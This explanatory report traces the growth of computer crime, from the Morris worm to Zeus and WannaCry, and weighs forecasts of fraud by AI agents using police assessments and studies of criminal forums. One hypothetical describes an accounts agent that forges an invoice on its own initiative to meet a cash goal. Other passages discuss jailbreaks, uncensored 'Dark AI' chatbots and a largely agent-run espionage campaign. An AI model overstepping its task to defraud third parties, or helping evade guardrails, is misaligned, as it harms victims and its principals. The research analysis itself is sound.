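# The growth of computer crime and what it says about future crime by autonomous AI systems

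## What computer crime is and why its growth is cited as a warning about machines

Computer crime, or cybercrime, covers offences against computers and offences committed with them. It includes locking a hospital's files and demanding a ransom, as well as swindling people out of their savings by email without breaking into any computer. The losses victims report have risen for two decades. Commentators often cite this rise as a sign that machines will soon commit fraud, steal bank and card data and attack networks with little or no human direction. By machines they mean AI agents, which are language models (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) connected to tools so that they can take many steps towards a goal without a human choosing each one.

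### Two kinds of offence

*Cyber crime* (McGuire and Dowling, 2013), a review of the evidence for the British Home Office, divides computer crime into two kinds, and British prosecutors use much the same division. A cyber-dependent crime is an offence that cannot exist without computers. In a ransomware attack, for example, a program scrambles the files on a victim's machine and the offender demands money for the key. A cyber-enabled crime is an older offence, such as fraud, that offenders use computers to commit on a larger scale or with a wider reach. Sending a forged bank email that asks for a password is cyber-enabled, since a swindler could have tried the same lie by post. Fraud of this sort may well be the most common computer crime, according to *Cybercrime*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales.

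Many schemes combine both kinds of crime. A thief who infects a computer to learn a banking password commits a cyber-dependent crime, and when he empties the account he commits an old-fashioned fraud. English law does not treat copying data as theft. The Crown Prosecution Service explains that confidential information is not property under the Theft Act, so prosecutors are likely to charge the unauthorised access instead. A copied password earns nothing by itself. Somebody has to sell it or use it, and then turn the proceeds into money the offender can spend. That last step, called cashing out, has proved much harder to automate than the copying.

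### How offenders came to divide the work

In the 1980s and early 1990s, computer criminals were few and fairly skilled. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe enthusiasts who met on electronic bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to break into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. Attacks were rare but did a lot of harm. The early World Wide Web then brought in many more people. In the communities that formed during the 1990s, newcomers, or "skids", ran tools that others had written, with little idea of how they worked, while a small elite kept up the older skills.

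The next change was more commercial than technical. The tools on sale were hard to use, and some people made a side business of helping buyers configure them. As the tools improved, their makers found it more profitable to sell access to a tool, with help included, than to sell the tool itself. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, a market in which specialists sell or rent out the separate parts of a crime. One group sells access to networks it has already broken into, while another rents out a botnet, a large set of infected computers under remote control. Hughes and colleagues date the shift from the 2000s and compare it to an industrial transition, because some kinds of computer crime now run on automated tools and a few low-paid workers with almost no technical skill.

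The Crown Prosecution Service likewise says that most offenders have relatively low skills and get what they lack from online criminal markets. So would-be offenders could buy expertise from other people long before they could get it from a chatbot.

### Software that offended without a person at each step

Automation in computer crime is older than the service market. Prosecutors distinguish three kinds of malicious program by how they get onto a machine. A virus needs a person to open an infected file. A trojan is disguised as something useful so that the victim installs it. A worm copies itself from computer to computer with no human action.

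Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released the best-known early worm on 2 November 1988. He wanted to show how poor network security was, and he designed the program to use little computer time and attract no attention, according to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction. Once released, the worm spread without his help. It got into computers by exploiting flaws in two common programs, guessing passwords, and using connections between computers that let users log in without a password. The first reports came at nine in the evening, and by early morning the worm was on thousands of computers. The GAO, Congress's auditor, called it the first such program to spread over a network automatically in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989).

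It also went well beyond what Morris intended. Each copy checked whether the next computer already carried the worm and, if so, normally left it alone. Morris worried that programmers would fake the answer to that check, so he had the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the check would take place, and copies piled up until machines crashed. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Experts, mostly at universities, had cleared the worm from most sites by Friday evening, two days after its release.

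Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. The press reported about 6,000, on a network of some 60,000. The GAO found that this number reportedly came from taking an estimate that a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were infected and applying it to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The worm was one of the most closely studied incidents of its day, so the hundredfold range in its estimated losses is a reason for caution about loss figures in general.

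Morris made no money from his worm, but Zeus, a trojan in circulation by 2007, was designed to steal money. It also left far more work for people to do than the worm had. The Los Angeles Times' *Dozens charged in schemes to steal from bank accounts using computer viruses* reported that criminals could buy Zeus as a kit on underground markets. According to the FBI's account, reported by the security news site Krebs on Security (2010), one gang in Ukraine had specialised versions of the program and emailed them to small and mid-sized American businesses.

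A diagram in the FBI's *Cyber Theft Ring* (2010) breaks the fraud into eight steps. Software carried out only two of them, infecting the victim's computer and sending back the banking passwords, and people did the rest. A coder wrote the program. A hacker collected the passwords, took remote control of a computer, logged in to the victim's bank account and sent the money to a "money mule", who passed it on to the organisers for a cut.

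One gang had a financial manager, a coder and a systems administrator who received an alert whenever the malware had compromised an account, according to a Justice Department announcement of the charges. A Justice Department affidavit names another member whose job was to supply mules. In a case that ended in a guilty plea, the department said gang members had posed to banks as the victims' employees. By late 2010 the FBI had counted 390 cases, with $220 million in attempted thefts and $70 million in actual losses, or roughly a third of the amount attempted.

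A later version, Gameover Zeus, appeared around September 2011 and infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers. *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, a Justice Department press release, cites an FBI figure of more than $100 million for the losses it caused but does not specify who ordered the fraudulent transfers. In a June 2014 speech on the same operation, the Justice Department attributed the transfers, including one of $6.9 million, to the software itself. If the speech was accurate, software was ordering fraudulent bank transfers years before capable language models existed. The criminals still had to control the accounts that received the money.

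WannaCry, released in May 2017, combined a worm with ransomware. It spread between Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, encrypted their files and displayed a ransom demand, all without an operator. By the usual estimate, it hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including some in British hospitals. Its makers, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, had built it on attack code leaked from the US National Security Agency. They collected little more than $100,000 in ransoms, and their payment system gave them no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. A security researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before it ran.

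In all three cases the software did the spreading or copying faster than any human crew could, following fixed instructions. Morris's worm could not respond to the overcrowding it was causing, and WannaCry could not negotiate with a hospital. When a scheme needed a plausible answer to a suspicious bank clerk, a person had to supply it. Language models can write that answer, which is much of why people now read the growth of computer crime as a forecast of crime by AI systems.

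### The inference, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument from past growth to future machine crime runs as follows.

1. Computer crime has grown.
2. It has grown because networks put money and data within criminals' reach.
3. What still limits it is human labour and skill.
4. AI can supply both.
5. Therefore machines will soon commit such crimes at scale.

Hardly anyone denies that computer crime has grown, but people disagree about how much. Yearly totals such as those of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) depend on victims filing complaints, and many never do, because their bank has refunded them or, for firms, because they fear for their reputation.

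Figures on the spread of networks support the explanation that computer crime grew because more computers were connected. According to the GAO, a database listed about 200 host computers on the early Internet in 1982, and the number had passed 60,000 by early 1989. By 2012, 80 per cent of households in Great Britain were online, according to McGuire and Dowling. But the market in criminal services grew over part of the same period, and cheaper tools would probably have raised crime even if the number of targets had not changed. To that extent, the growth in crime reflects how well offenders organised themselves, and it is less clear what to project from it.

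The claim about labour and skill is the most contested, and one half could be true without the other. Skill looks like a weak limit if most offenders have little of it and buy the rest. Labour looks like a stronger one, since Hughes and colleagues count the dull work of administration, customer management and cashing out among the main obstacles to a bigger criminal business. But that work is hard partly because police, security staff and the companies that run the infrastructure keep obstructing it. A gang short of mules needs people willing to receive stolen money, and it is not obvious that AI labour would help.

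Whether AI can supply what is missing is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between stages of a crime. For example, a system that writes a convincing letter may still fail to get money out of a bank. Hughes and colleagues, who studied criminal forums, see little sign so far that AI has lowered the skill barrier. Those who disagree point to what newer agents have done in tests and real incidents.

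Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing else starts to limit crime once labour becomes cheap, and if defenders gain less from the same technology than attackers do. The conclusion is also vague, because a person can have a machine do anything from writing a single email to running the whole scheme.

### Four degrees of AI involvement

In business email compromise, a forged or hijacked message persuades a firm to pay the wrong account. For example, a building firm might owe a timber merchant $80,000 and receive a message in the merchant's name that gives a new bank account and asks for payment there. If the builder pays, it loses the money.

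Suppose first that a fraudster picks the builder, finds out about the debt and asks a chatbot to rewrite his clumsy draft in the merchant's usual tone. He sends the message, answers the builder's questions and collects the money himself. This is *AI-assisted crime*, in which a person carries out the crime and uses AI for some tasks.

In *supervised AI crime*, an AI agent carries out most of the steps while a person chooses targets and approves key decisions. In a payment fraud, for example, the agent searches for firms with large unpaid bills and corresponds with them. The fraudster picks a builder to target from a list, reads the payment request before it is sent and decides where the money goes.

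In *delegated AI crime*, a person sets the goal and an AI agent does the rest. For example, a fraudster tells the agent to make money from false invoices. The agent finds a builder, whose name the fraudster may never learn. It then writes the message, deals with an accounts clerk who calls to check, and moves $80,000 on before the bank can recall it.

In an *uninstructed offence*, no person sets out to commit fraud. A plumbing contractor who also works for the builder tells the AI agent that handles his accounts to bring in as much cash as it can before the end of the month. The agent has access to email and finds that the builder owes money to the timber merchant. It sends the builder a forged notice in the merchant's name with the plumber's account number on it. A bookkeeper who did this would be guilty of fraud, but the plumber never asked the agent to do it.

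The last two cases are easy to confuse, and Morris's trial helps to separate them. He argued that he had never meant to disable anyone's computer. The Second Circuit held that the statute required him to intend the unauthorised access but not the damage, and his sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 stood. A fraudster whose agent robs ten times as many firms as he expected is in much the same position, because he intended the offence but not its scale. The plumber did not ask for an offence, and it is not clear that the agent can be guilty in his place. The English offence of unauthorised access, for instance, requires the offender to know that the access is unauthorised, and the law was written with people in mind. "Uninstructed offence" therefore means only an act that would be a crime if a person did it.

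In all four cases, the builder would file the same complaint about a forged message, a wrong account and the loss of $80,000. A rise in the total number of such complaints could come from any mix of the four cases, including a mix that involves no AI.

There are three competing views of what the growth of computer crime implies about its future. One is that criminals will soon hand whole crimes to AI agents, because an agent costs less than a crew and can work on thousands of victims at once. Others, including Hughes and colleagues, expect AI to speed up the existing trade in criminal services without transforming it. The third view is that AI systems may commit crimes without any human asking them to, as the plumber's agent did, because breaking the law helps them achieve the goal they were given.

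## The view that criminals will soon hand whole crimes to AI agents

Police and security agencies are the most prominent holders of this view, and INTERPOL, which links the police forces of 196 countries, takes it furthest. When it released its latest assessment of financial fraud, INTERPOL (2026) wrote that AI agents "can autonomously plan and execute complete fraud campaigns", from scouting for victims to demanding a ransom, which would amount to delegated crime. Gulf News' *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442 billion in 2025* reports that INTERPOL also expects offending to escalate significantly over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is easier to get and fraud is easy to take up.

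INTERPOL described what AI agents can do now, but its announcement of 16 March 2026 cited no case in which an agent had done it. Its list of stages also ends at the ransom demand. Someone still has to collect and launder the money. Criminal networks buy this as a service, according to Help Net Security's article on the same assessment, *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

A year earlier, Europol, the EU's police agency, wrote in its *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) that fully autonomous AI "could pave the way for entirely AI-controlled criminal networks". It gave no date or probability. It wrote, more modestly, that criminals now use AI to automate phishing (forged messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and large attacks, and so reach more victims with fewer resources. Europol draws on thousands of investigations a year,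 so it is a good source on what gangs do now, but its sentence about AI-controlled networks is a conjecture about technology that it treated as still to come.

British agencies make narrower forecasts and give their probabilities on a common scale. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) says it is "highly likely", meaning a chance of 80 to 90 per cent, that sellers of criminal services will increasingly supply AI to low-skilled offenders over the next five years. It forecasts that AI will automate "elements of" cyber attacks rather than whole attacks.

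The agency came closest to predicting delegated crime in a forecast about companion apps, which are chatbots that act as a friend or partner. It thought gangs would probably build their own to coax users into sharing secrets, then use those secrets for blackmail. Software would handle every conversation with the victim until the gang made its threat. The agency cited a 2025 survey in which 36 per cent of British respondents had used an AI companion at least once, so gangs would have little trouble finding victims.

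The newest official forecast is in the annual review that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, published on 3 November 2026. The NCSC expects that by 2028 criminals or states will have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure such as hospitals or power stations. A summary by the trade association techUK, *NCSC Annual Review*, gives the probability as "likely", while The News International's *AI malware attacks likely within 2 years* quotes the NCSC as writing "highly likely", a stronger claim on the official scale. A gang could fulfil this forecast while its members still chose the hospital, negotiated the ransom and collected it.

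Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, told the launch audience that Britain faced "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. He added that AI had not produced new ways to attack. His warning was about the number and pace of attacks, and it would apply whether people or AI agents carried them out.

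### The argument from labour

The bolder forecasts start from the premise that crime is profitable. Offenders keep most of what they make. Europol estimates that European authorities confiscate only about 2 per cent of illicit proceeds. The National Assessment Centre (2026), the National Crime Agency's analysis unit, concluded that organised groups are almost certainly still drawn to fraud because they see it as low-risk. Many of them would probably commit more fraud if they could. This part of the argument is well supported.

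On this view, the need for staff holds criminals back. The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* explains that in a romance or investment scam, a trained worker has to keep up a conversation for weeks in the victim's own language, which limits how many victims a gang can work on at once. Suppose one worker can manage 20 such conversations. A gang with 100 workers can then court 2,000 people, and to reach 4,000 it must find, house and supervise another 100 workers. If software could hold the conversations, the gang would only have to pay for more computing.

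The size of the workforce suggests that the limit is real. INTERPOL estimates that hundreds of thousands of people are in scam centres, compounds where gangs run online fraud. The gangs trafficked many of them and force them to work. But the limit applies mainly to crimes that depend on long conversations. WannaCry spread without anyone directing it, and a gang that sends the same forged parcel notice to a million phones needs few staff until people start to reply.

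The evidence only partly supports the next step, that agents remove the limit. The National Crime Agency expects AI translation to let offenders who speak no English target British victims more plausibly, which would widen the pool of usable workers. Chainalysis, a company that sells cryptocurrency tracing, compared scam operations that had visible links to sellers of AI tools with operations that had none. The Next Web reports that operations with these links received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for those without. The difference could arise because AI lets each worker handle more victims, or because large, busy operations are the most likely to buy AI tools.

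Neither finding shows an agent replacing the worker. If a tool lets one person handle 60 conversations instead of 20, the gang still needs that person. If chatbots could already do the job alone, gangs would have less reason to traffic people across continents. Help Net Security reports that by late 2025 the people trafficked into scam centres came from nearly 80 nationalities, up from 66 in the first quarter of that year, and that new centres had appeared in West Africa, Central America and the Middle East. The number of nationalities is a poor measure of the number of workers, and forced labour may be so cheap that gangs keep it even when software could do the job. Still, the increase is some evidence that gangs are not cutting their workforce.

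If a gang got an agent to run a fraud from start to finish, the criminal service market could spread the method, as it did with Zeus and rented botnets. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, said skilled criminals were highly likely to focus on getting round the safeguards on AI models and to sell the resulting tools "as a service". The NCSC expected this to help novices, though "from a low base". The National Assessment Centre found that criminals already use ready-made fraud products and generative AI to make it easier to get into fraud.

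The precedents are good, but they concern only parts of crimes, and buyers of Zeus still needed a crew. The owner of an agent that earned money without a crew could run more copies and keep the proceeds, whereas selling it would create competitors. Renting it out, however, would bring a steady income while customers took much of the legal risk, and many malware writers have rented out their tools for that reason. A working agent would therefore probably reach the market eventually, but the claim that it would do so quickly is a guess.

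The final step in the argument is that offenders who do not adopt agents will lose out to those who do. This relies on an analogy with ordinary business. The National Crime Agency is almost certain that offenders will favour technology that raises profits and lowers the perceived risk of getting caught, but that does not mean offenders who work without it will be driven out. A fraudster who works by hand loses nothing when someone else's agent defrauds a different victim. He would suffer if automated fraud became so common that banks delayed more payments and people stopped trusting strangers' messages, but those defences would hinder the agents as well.

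### How earlier forecasts turned out

Some predictions of crime by machines are now old enough to check. The best known are in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues published in February 2018. Its 26 authors, from universities, campaign groups and the AI company OpenAI, looked about five years ahead. At the time, the only publicly known uses of AI in attacks were experiments by security researchers. The authors expected criminals to follow soon, if they had not already.

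Brundage and colleagues' main point about computer crime was that AI would make it easier to send tailored messages on a large scale, by doing the research and the writing. Attackers could already send a crude message to many people, but studying one person and writing a message likely to fool him took too much work to repeat for many targets. They also expected attackers to imitate voices, automate the search for software flaws, and use AI for routine tasks such as processing payments and talking to ransomware victims.

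Voice imitation seems to have come first. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent €220,000 to a Hungarian account because he believed he was on the phone with the boss of its German parent company. The firm's insurer blamed voice-imitating software, although nobody published proof. Cheap tailored messages took longer. They became available to any offender when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, close to the end of the five years. By 2026 the National Crime Agency listed fraud among the crimes in which offenders' use of AI was most visible.

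The use of AI to search for software flaws came later than forecast. In 2026, eight years after the prediction, the National Crime Agency described AI as finding flaws faster. Some of the best evidence comes from defenders. In an NCSC pilot project, AI uncovered hundreds of potential flaws in the British government's own code, according to techUK. The routine business of crime has changed least. Organised groups often hand their money laundering to specialist networks, the National Crime Agency reports, and people run those networks. Brundage and colleagues also illustrated their forecast with more dramatic scenes, including a cleaning robot that carries a bomb to a finance minister, but nothing like that has come to light.

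The forecasters mostly picked the right tasks but expected some of them too early. However, most of their forecasts about computer crime were about individual tasks, and people can still run a gang that uses AI for every one of those tasks. The forecasters' success is therefore weak evidence about whether criminals will hand whole crimes to AI agents.

In January 2024 the NCSC predicted that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks over the next two years by improving attackers' existing methods. It thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The prediction about methods has held up. Almost three years later the NCSC reported that none of the AI use it had seen in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*.

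In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and wrote that skilled attackers would need to "remain in the loop". On the official scale, "unlikely" means a chance of between a quarter and a third. Within six months Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that state-backed hackers had left most of the work in an espionage campaign to an AI agent, while people chose the targets and approved key steps. Because people supervised the campaign, it was narrowly consistent with the forecast, but it showed how little human work remained in at least one operation. The absence of new classes of attack is not reassuring, since an agent could run a whole break-in with methods that are twenty years old.

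### What agents can do and what offenders adopt

Critics object that forecasters keep confusing what a system can do with what offenders will use. AI models improved a great deal in 2025, yet the National Crime Agency found that the overall capabilities of the cybercriminals who attack Britain did not increase that year. Some did more damage than before, but they did it by manipulating people, which is an old skill. The NCSC's November 2026 review also supports this objection. Among large organisations, 88 per cent of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or an attack on a public-facing application or a remote-access service, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. All four methods are older than language models. The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an AI agent can also send a phishing email, and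 the victim would record it in the same way.

Criminals who already have a profitable business might also hesitate to hand whole crimes to AI agents. In January 2024, according to the NCSC, the National Crime Agency thought it unlikely that any other kind of cybercrime would displace ransomware that year, because of its rewards and its established business model. A gang with a reliable income from ransomware would risk a lot by using an agent that might threaten the wrong victim, accept a tenth of the ransom or leave a trail to the gang's accounts, and it could not sue the agent's supplier if that happened.

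Those who expect delegated crime reply that adoption usually lags and then jumps, as it did with ransomware. In December 1989 Joseph Popp, an American biologist, posted some 20,000 floppy disks labelled as information about AIDS. The program on them later hid the user's files and displayed a demand for $189, payable to a post office box in Panama. Ransomware remained a minor form of computer crime for more than twenty years. It grew rapidly after September 2013, when the makers of CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in bitcoin or prepaid vouchers, and within a few years it was among the most lucrative forms. An estimate of its potential made in 2005 from the number of offenders using it would have been far too low.

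The example supports the reply, but it also shows that the jump depended on a way to collect money anonymously from thousands of strangers. Programs that could lock files had existed all along, but gangs had lacked this way to collect money, and better locking software would not have provided it. Progress in AI may well set off delegated crime if the obstacle is that agents are unreliable, but it could change little if the obstacle is the lack of a safe way to cash out at scale.

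The reply is also weak because it fits almost any result. Its holders can count a year in which few criminals use agents as part of the lag, and a year in which many do as the jump. To make a real prediction, they would have to name the signs they expect in advance. One would be sellers who, for a share of the takings, rent out agents that run a fraud from first message to final payment. Another would be scam centres that cut staff while their income rises.

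## The view that AI speeds up existing crime without transforming it

Criminals advertise on online forums, so a market in agents that run whole frauds would probably leave traces there. Hughes and colleagues searched an archive of forum posts and found almost none. Their study, released in March 2026 and later extended with posts up to July, is the fullest case for the view that AI makes existing crime faster and larger without changing who commits it or how they organise. Forum members were using AI to write spam, chat with the targets of romance scams and produce ordinary code, but hardly anyone claimed to have handed a criminal business over to it.

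On this view, the harm could still grow a great deal. A gang that sends three times as many convincing messages may steal far more money with the same staff and methods. Ben Collier, a co-author, nevertheless told industry "don't panic yet" in a statement from the University of Edinburgh. He thought the more immediate danger was that firms and the public would adopt poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could then attack with little effort or skill.

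### Criminal groups as start-ups

The argument starts from economics. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) proposed studying computer criminals as entrepreneurs. They explained on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers, that the people who steal bank passwords are not the people who used to burgle houses. The password thieves have different skills and organisation, and they face the problems of a technology start-up. The big difference from a real start-up is that a malware gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it has to pay its members and fund any new product from its profits. Anderson and colleagues compared this to running a start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

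Hughes and colleagues predict that criminals will take up AI slowly and piecemeal, mostly after ordinary businesses have worked out how to use it. A gang with no research budget rarely invents technology and instead adapts what already works in industry. A failed experiment costs the gang its own money, and the police may arrest the experimenters.

This reasoning is weaker for AI agents than for most technologies, because a gang can pay a monthly fee for the same agent an accountancy firm uses. The authors partly accept this. They think new criminal markets are likely if agents transform commercial work, and suggest that they found so little partly because most firms had not managed full automation either. Their forecast therefore depends on how well agents do in legitimate business, and could soon be out of date.

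Anderson and colleagues also model how a computer crime grows in six stages. A romance scam, in which the offender pretends to be in love and then asks for money, can illustrate these stages.

1. Preconditions: dating sites and messaging apps let a stranger contact thousands of people, and online payments let them send him money.
2. Barriers to entry: the scammer needs photographs of a plausible person, a story and a good command of the victim's language.
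3. Paths to scale: he can buy ready-made sets of pictures and scripts, or hire people to hold more conversations.
4. Bottlenecks: each victim takes hours of attention, and each payment needs an account to receive it.
5. Absent or frustrated defenders: dating sites delete some false profiles, but the police can seldom reach a scammer abroad, and many victims are too ashamed to report him.
6. Saturation: rival scammers approach the same people, who become suspicious, and each conversation earns less.

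A chatbot helps a scammer most with the language and the hours of attention, but does little to help him find accounts to receive the payments. Suppose it lets him hold ten times as many conversations, but he can find accounts for only four times as many payments. His income rises fourfold at best, and further improvements to the chatbot earn him nothing. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect AI to affect crime less than its abilities would suggest. They may underestimate its effect on crimes where attention is the tightest limit.

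### A gang in a box, or a faster version of the same trade

The paper describes two scenarios as the upper and lower limits of what AI might do to this trade. The upper one, the Stand-Alone Complex, is named after an anime series in which networked computers give rise to mass crime with no apparent origin. In this scenario, somebody packages an entire criminal service business as a "crime-gang-in-a-box", and a single buyer runs it for passive income. AI agents do most of the work, though people still have to repair unreliable tools and react to police and rivals. In this report's terms, that is somewhere between supervised and delegated crime. Gangs would also fight harder over infected computers, servers and payment channels, because cheap labour does not make these less scarce.

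The lower scenario is Vibercrime, named after "vibe coding", the practice of having a model write software from plain-language requests while paying little attention to the code. In this scenario, skilled offenders work somewhat faster, but they spend part of the time they save checking the results. Novices enter the market more easily and fill it with fragile programs they do not understand. The main criminal business models do not change.

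However, Hughes and colleagues also write that the lower scenario would drastically cut the staff needed to start and expand a criminal business, which is hard to reconcile with an industry whose organisation barely changes. They do not say how much faster existing crime would have to become before it counted as a new kind of crime, so a gang that shrank from fifty people to five could fit either scenario.

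### How the researchers used the forum archive

The evidence comes from CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. The researchers searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They kept the 97,895 threads that contained a match and had started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025. Many had little to do with AI, because a single mention of a "model" of any kind could bring in a whole thread.

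Two of the researchers read about 3,200 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from topics that software had formed by grouping similar threads. They found the remaining 2,600 or so by using a language model to pick out discussions of AI coding. One of the two also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

The researchers report serious faults in both automatic methods. When they checked the grouping software on six AI boards on one site, they found that it had left 43.7 per cent of the threads outside any topic. Across the archive, they never found more than 100 threads a month in the 11 topics about AI. If the software missed the same share everywhere, the true peak would be nearer 180, which is still very few.

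The language model was worse. About four in five of the threads it picked were relevant, but its more precise labels, such as marking a thread as a case of someone overcoming a barrier with AI, were almost always wrong. Its selection was also misleading by itself, because it consisted mostly of talk about AI coding, which the other samples showed to be a small part of what members did with AI. The study is therefore better evidence of how offenders use AI than of how many use it.

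### "Dark AI" and the guardrails

Newspapers and security companies have given much attention to "Dark AI", chatbots that sellers advertise as free of guardrails and often as specially trained for crime, of which WormGPT is the best known. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and much speculation about the future of hacking, but no significant evidence that these products had helped a beginner build a working tool. In 2024 the self-described developers of one such chatbot withdrew it and complained about the press coverage. They said it was just a chatbot without restrictions, and that anyone could do as well or better with the freely available model it was built on or with a well-known jailbreak, a way of getting a model to answer requests its developer meant it to refuse.

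Other studies found a similarly small market. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 32 listings that involved uncensored models among 16,106 collected from three forums, and 62.5 per cent of the 32 promoted products such as WormGPT. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) counted 27 criminal AI products in 50 conversations from the first seven months of 2025. WormGPT appeared in 13 conversations, FraudGPT in nine and DarkGPT in eight, while 21 of the products appeared only once or twice. A significant share of the tools were of little value or were scams against the buyers. Forum members also worried that a seller might build in a back door and take whatever the buyer stole, or that the service might be a trap.

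Most offenders who wanted AI help therefore turned to the ordinary chatbots, whose developers had built in guardrails. Early jailbreaks worked well, according to Hughes and colleagues. From late 2024 members complained that new ones were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Many switched to models they could download and run themselves, which no company can update to close a loophole. These models were slower and less capable, and they needed expensive hardware. One contributor quoted by Dupont and colleagues dismissed them as useless for serious work. Experienced members also believed that OpenAI and Anthropic monitored conversations and helped the police, which was a further deterrent to using those companies' chatbots.

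The paper presents this as compelling evidence that guardrails work, by adding enough cost and trouble to stop most people from using AI for crime on a large scale. Complaints on a forum are imperfect evidence, because a member with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it private. But a comparison with fake nude images supports the conclusion. In 2023 forum sellers charged for making these images, with one seller's prices starting at $1 a picture, which suggests that most customers could not make their own. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexualised images of real people with few restrictions, and the abuse became widespread enough to prompt calls for a ban on the platform.

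This protection depends on downloadable models being worse than the best commercial ones. If a downloadable model can do everything an offender needs, it no longer matters much that the commercial models would refuse to help.

### Why coding help changed so little

Hughes and colleagues found little sign that AI helped beginners most. Many people had expected it to, since a novice can describe a program in plain English instead of writing it. Members who tried this said they already needed to know some programming to ask for the right thing and spot the mistakes. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that such methods would make a threat analyst's job easy.

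Forums are full of scripts that others have written and tested, so a beginner gains little from using AI to generate one that may not work. Many newcomers also joined to learn from other hackers and belong to a community, and some resented replies that a chatbot had obviously written.

Experienced coders got more out of AI, mainly as a time saver. They used it instead of searching for error messages and looking up commands, often in their legitimate jobs or hobby projects. Some worried that they were losing their own skills. The study found no credible account of a forum member using a language model to discover a new software flaw or meaningfully improve the harmful part of a malicious program. This limit on what these offenders did with AI is weak evidence of what the models could do, since defenders in the NCSC's pilot project did find potential flaws with AI.

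If a lack of technical skill was never the main obstacle, making skill easier to acquire will not lead to much more crime. That part of the argument is persuasive for low-level crime, where people copy scripts and rent services, but much less so for break-ins at well-defended companies, where skilled intruders are scarce and few of the archive's members would have been able to carry one out.

### Spam, romance scams and the missing agents

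People had adopted AI in trades that already depended on volume. One is search spam, in which people fill websites with text, raise their Google rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024 the spammers complained that their income was falling because people were asking chatbots instead of searching, and Google had begun to answer queries with its own AI summaries. They responded by using language models to write far more pages. Others generated e-books to sell. Small schemes of this kind often earned only a few hundred dollars a week. People still had to edit the text, partly to keep Google from marking the sites down as low quality.

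AI was also useful for avoiding detection. Platforms catch mass-produced accounts and messages by looking for repeated patterns, and a language model can word each message differently. Hughes and colleagues consider this one of the more important uses they found, although it extends an old skill. Bot operators had long added random delays and a little human activity to avoid such patterns.

Romance scammers, and people who pose as women to sell sexual chat and pictures, used AI in two ways. Some tried to hold more conversations at once, but other members warned that a complicated question would expose the chatbot. Others used AI to take more care over fewer targets. One seller said in 2025 that he answered messages in a cloned voice, sent photographs as proof of identity and occasionally made a live video call with a false face. Some members thought chatbots had made customers so suspicious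 that a real person could charge more.

The researchers found almost no discussion of agents that would run the business side of crime. Nobody on these forums seemed to be selling AI services to set up servers, manage botnets, cash out or operate booters, which knock websites offline for a fee. This is the most important negative finding for the dispute over delegated crime. These chores hold back growth, and existing tools could in theory have automated much of the work, so the researchers would have expected at least some shared guides by then.

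Dupont and colleagues found people trying to automate conversations with victims. In May 2025 a seller on a more exclusive forum advertised software that would phone people in several languages, speak like a real person and transfer calls to the buyer's own call centre. At least some customers, then, apparently still employed human callers. Contributors elsewhere discussed agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. These are early attempts at the kind of market that Hughes and colleagues could not find, though an advertisement does not prove that a product works.

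Dupont expects fraudsters to benefit from AI sooner than malware writers, though he called this assessment very uncertain. In Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, he said that profits from fraud are easier to reach and that individuals have less protection than organisations, which increasingly use AI to defend themselves.

### What changed in 2026

The extended study covers 175,290 threads up to 10 July 2026, and its new findings come from a reading of 575 of them. From January, forum members began using Claude for coding in large numbers, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. They mostly used it to write the general software that any online business needs. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results, and complaints about programs that had become too tangled to maintain grew much more common.

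Faster programming did not bring easy money. Members announced that they had finished a program with AI, then complained that they could not make money from it. Prices for software work fell, and swindlers offered other members fake access to Claude. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the paper again attributes to better guardrails. Members discussed agents mainly as a way to do dull administrative work and run bots. Operators increasingly used racks of mobile phones to get past platforms' device checks, so some of the new automation required more physical equipment.

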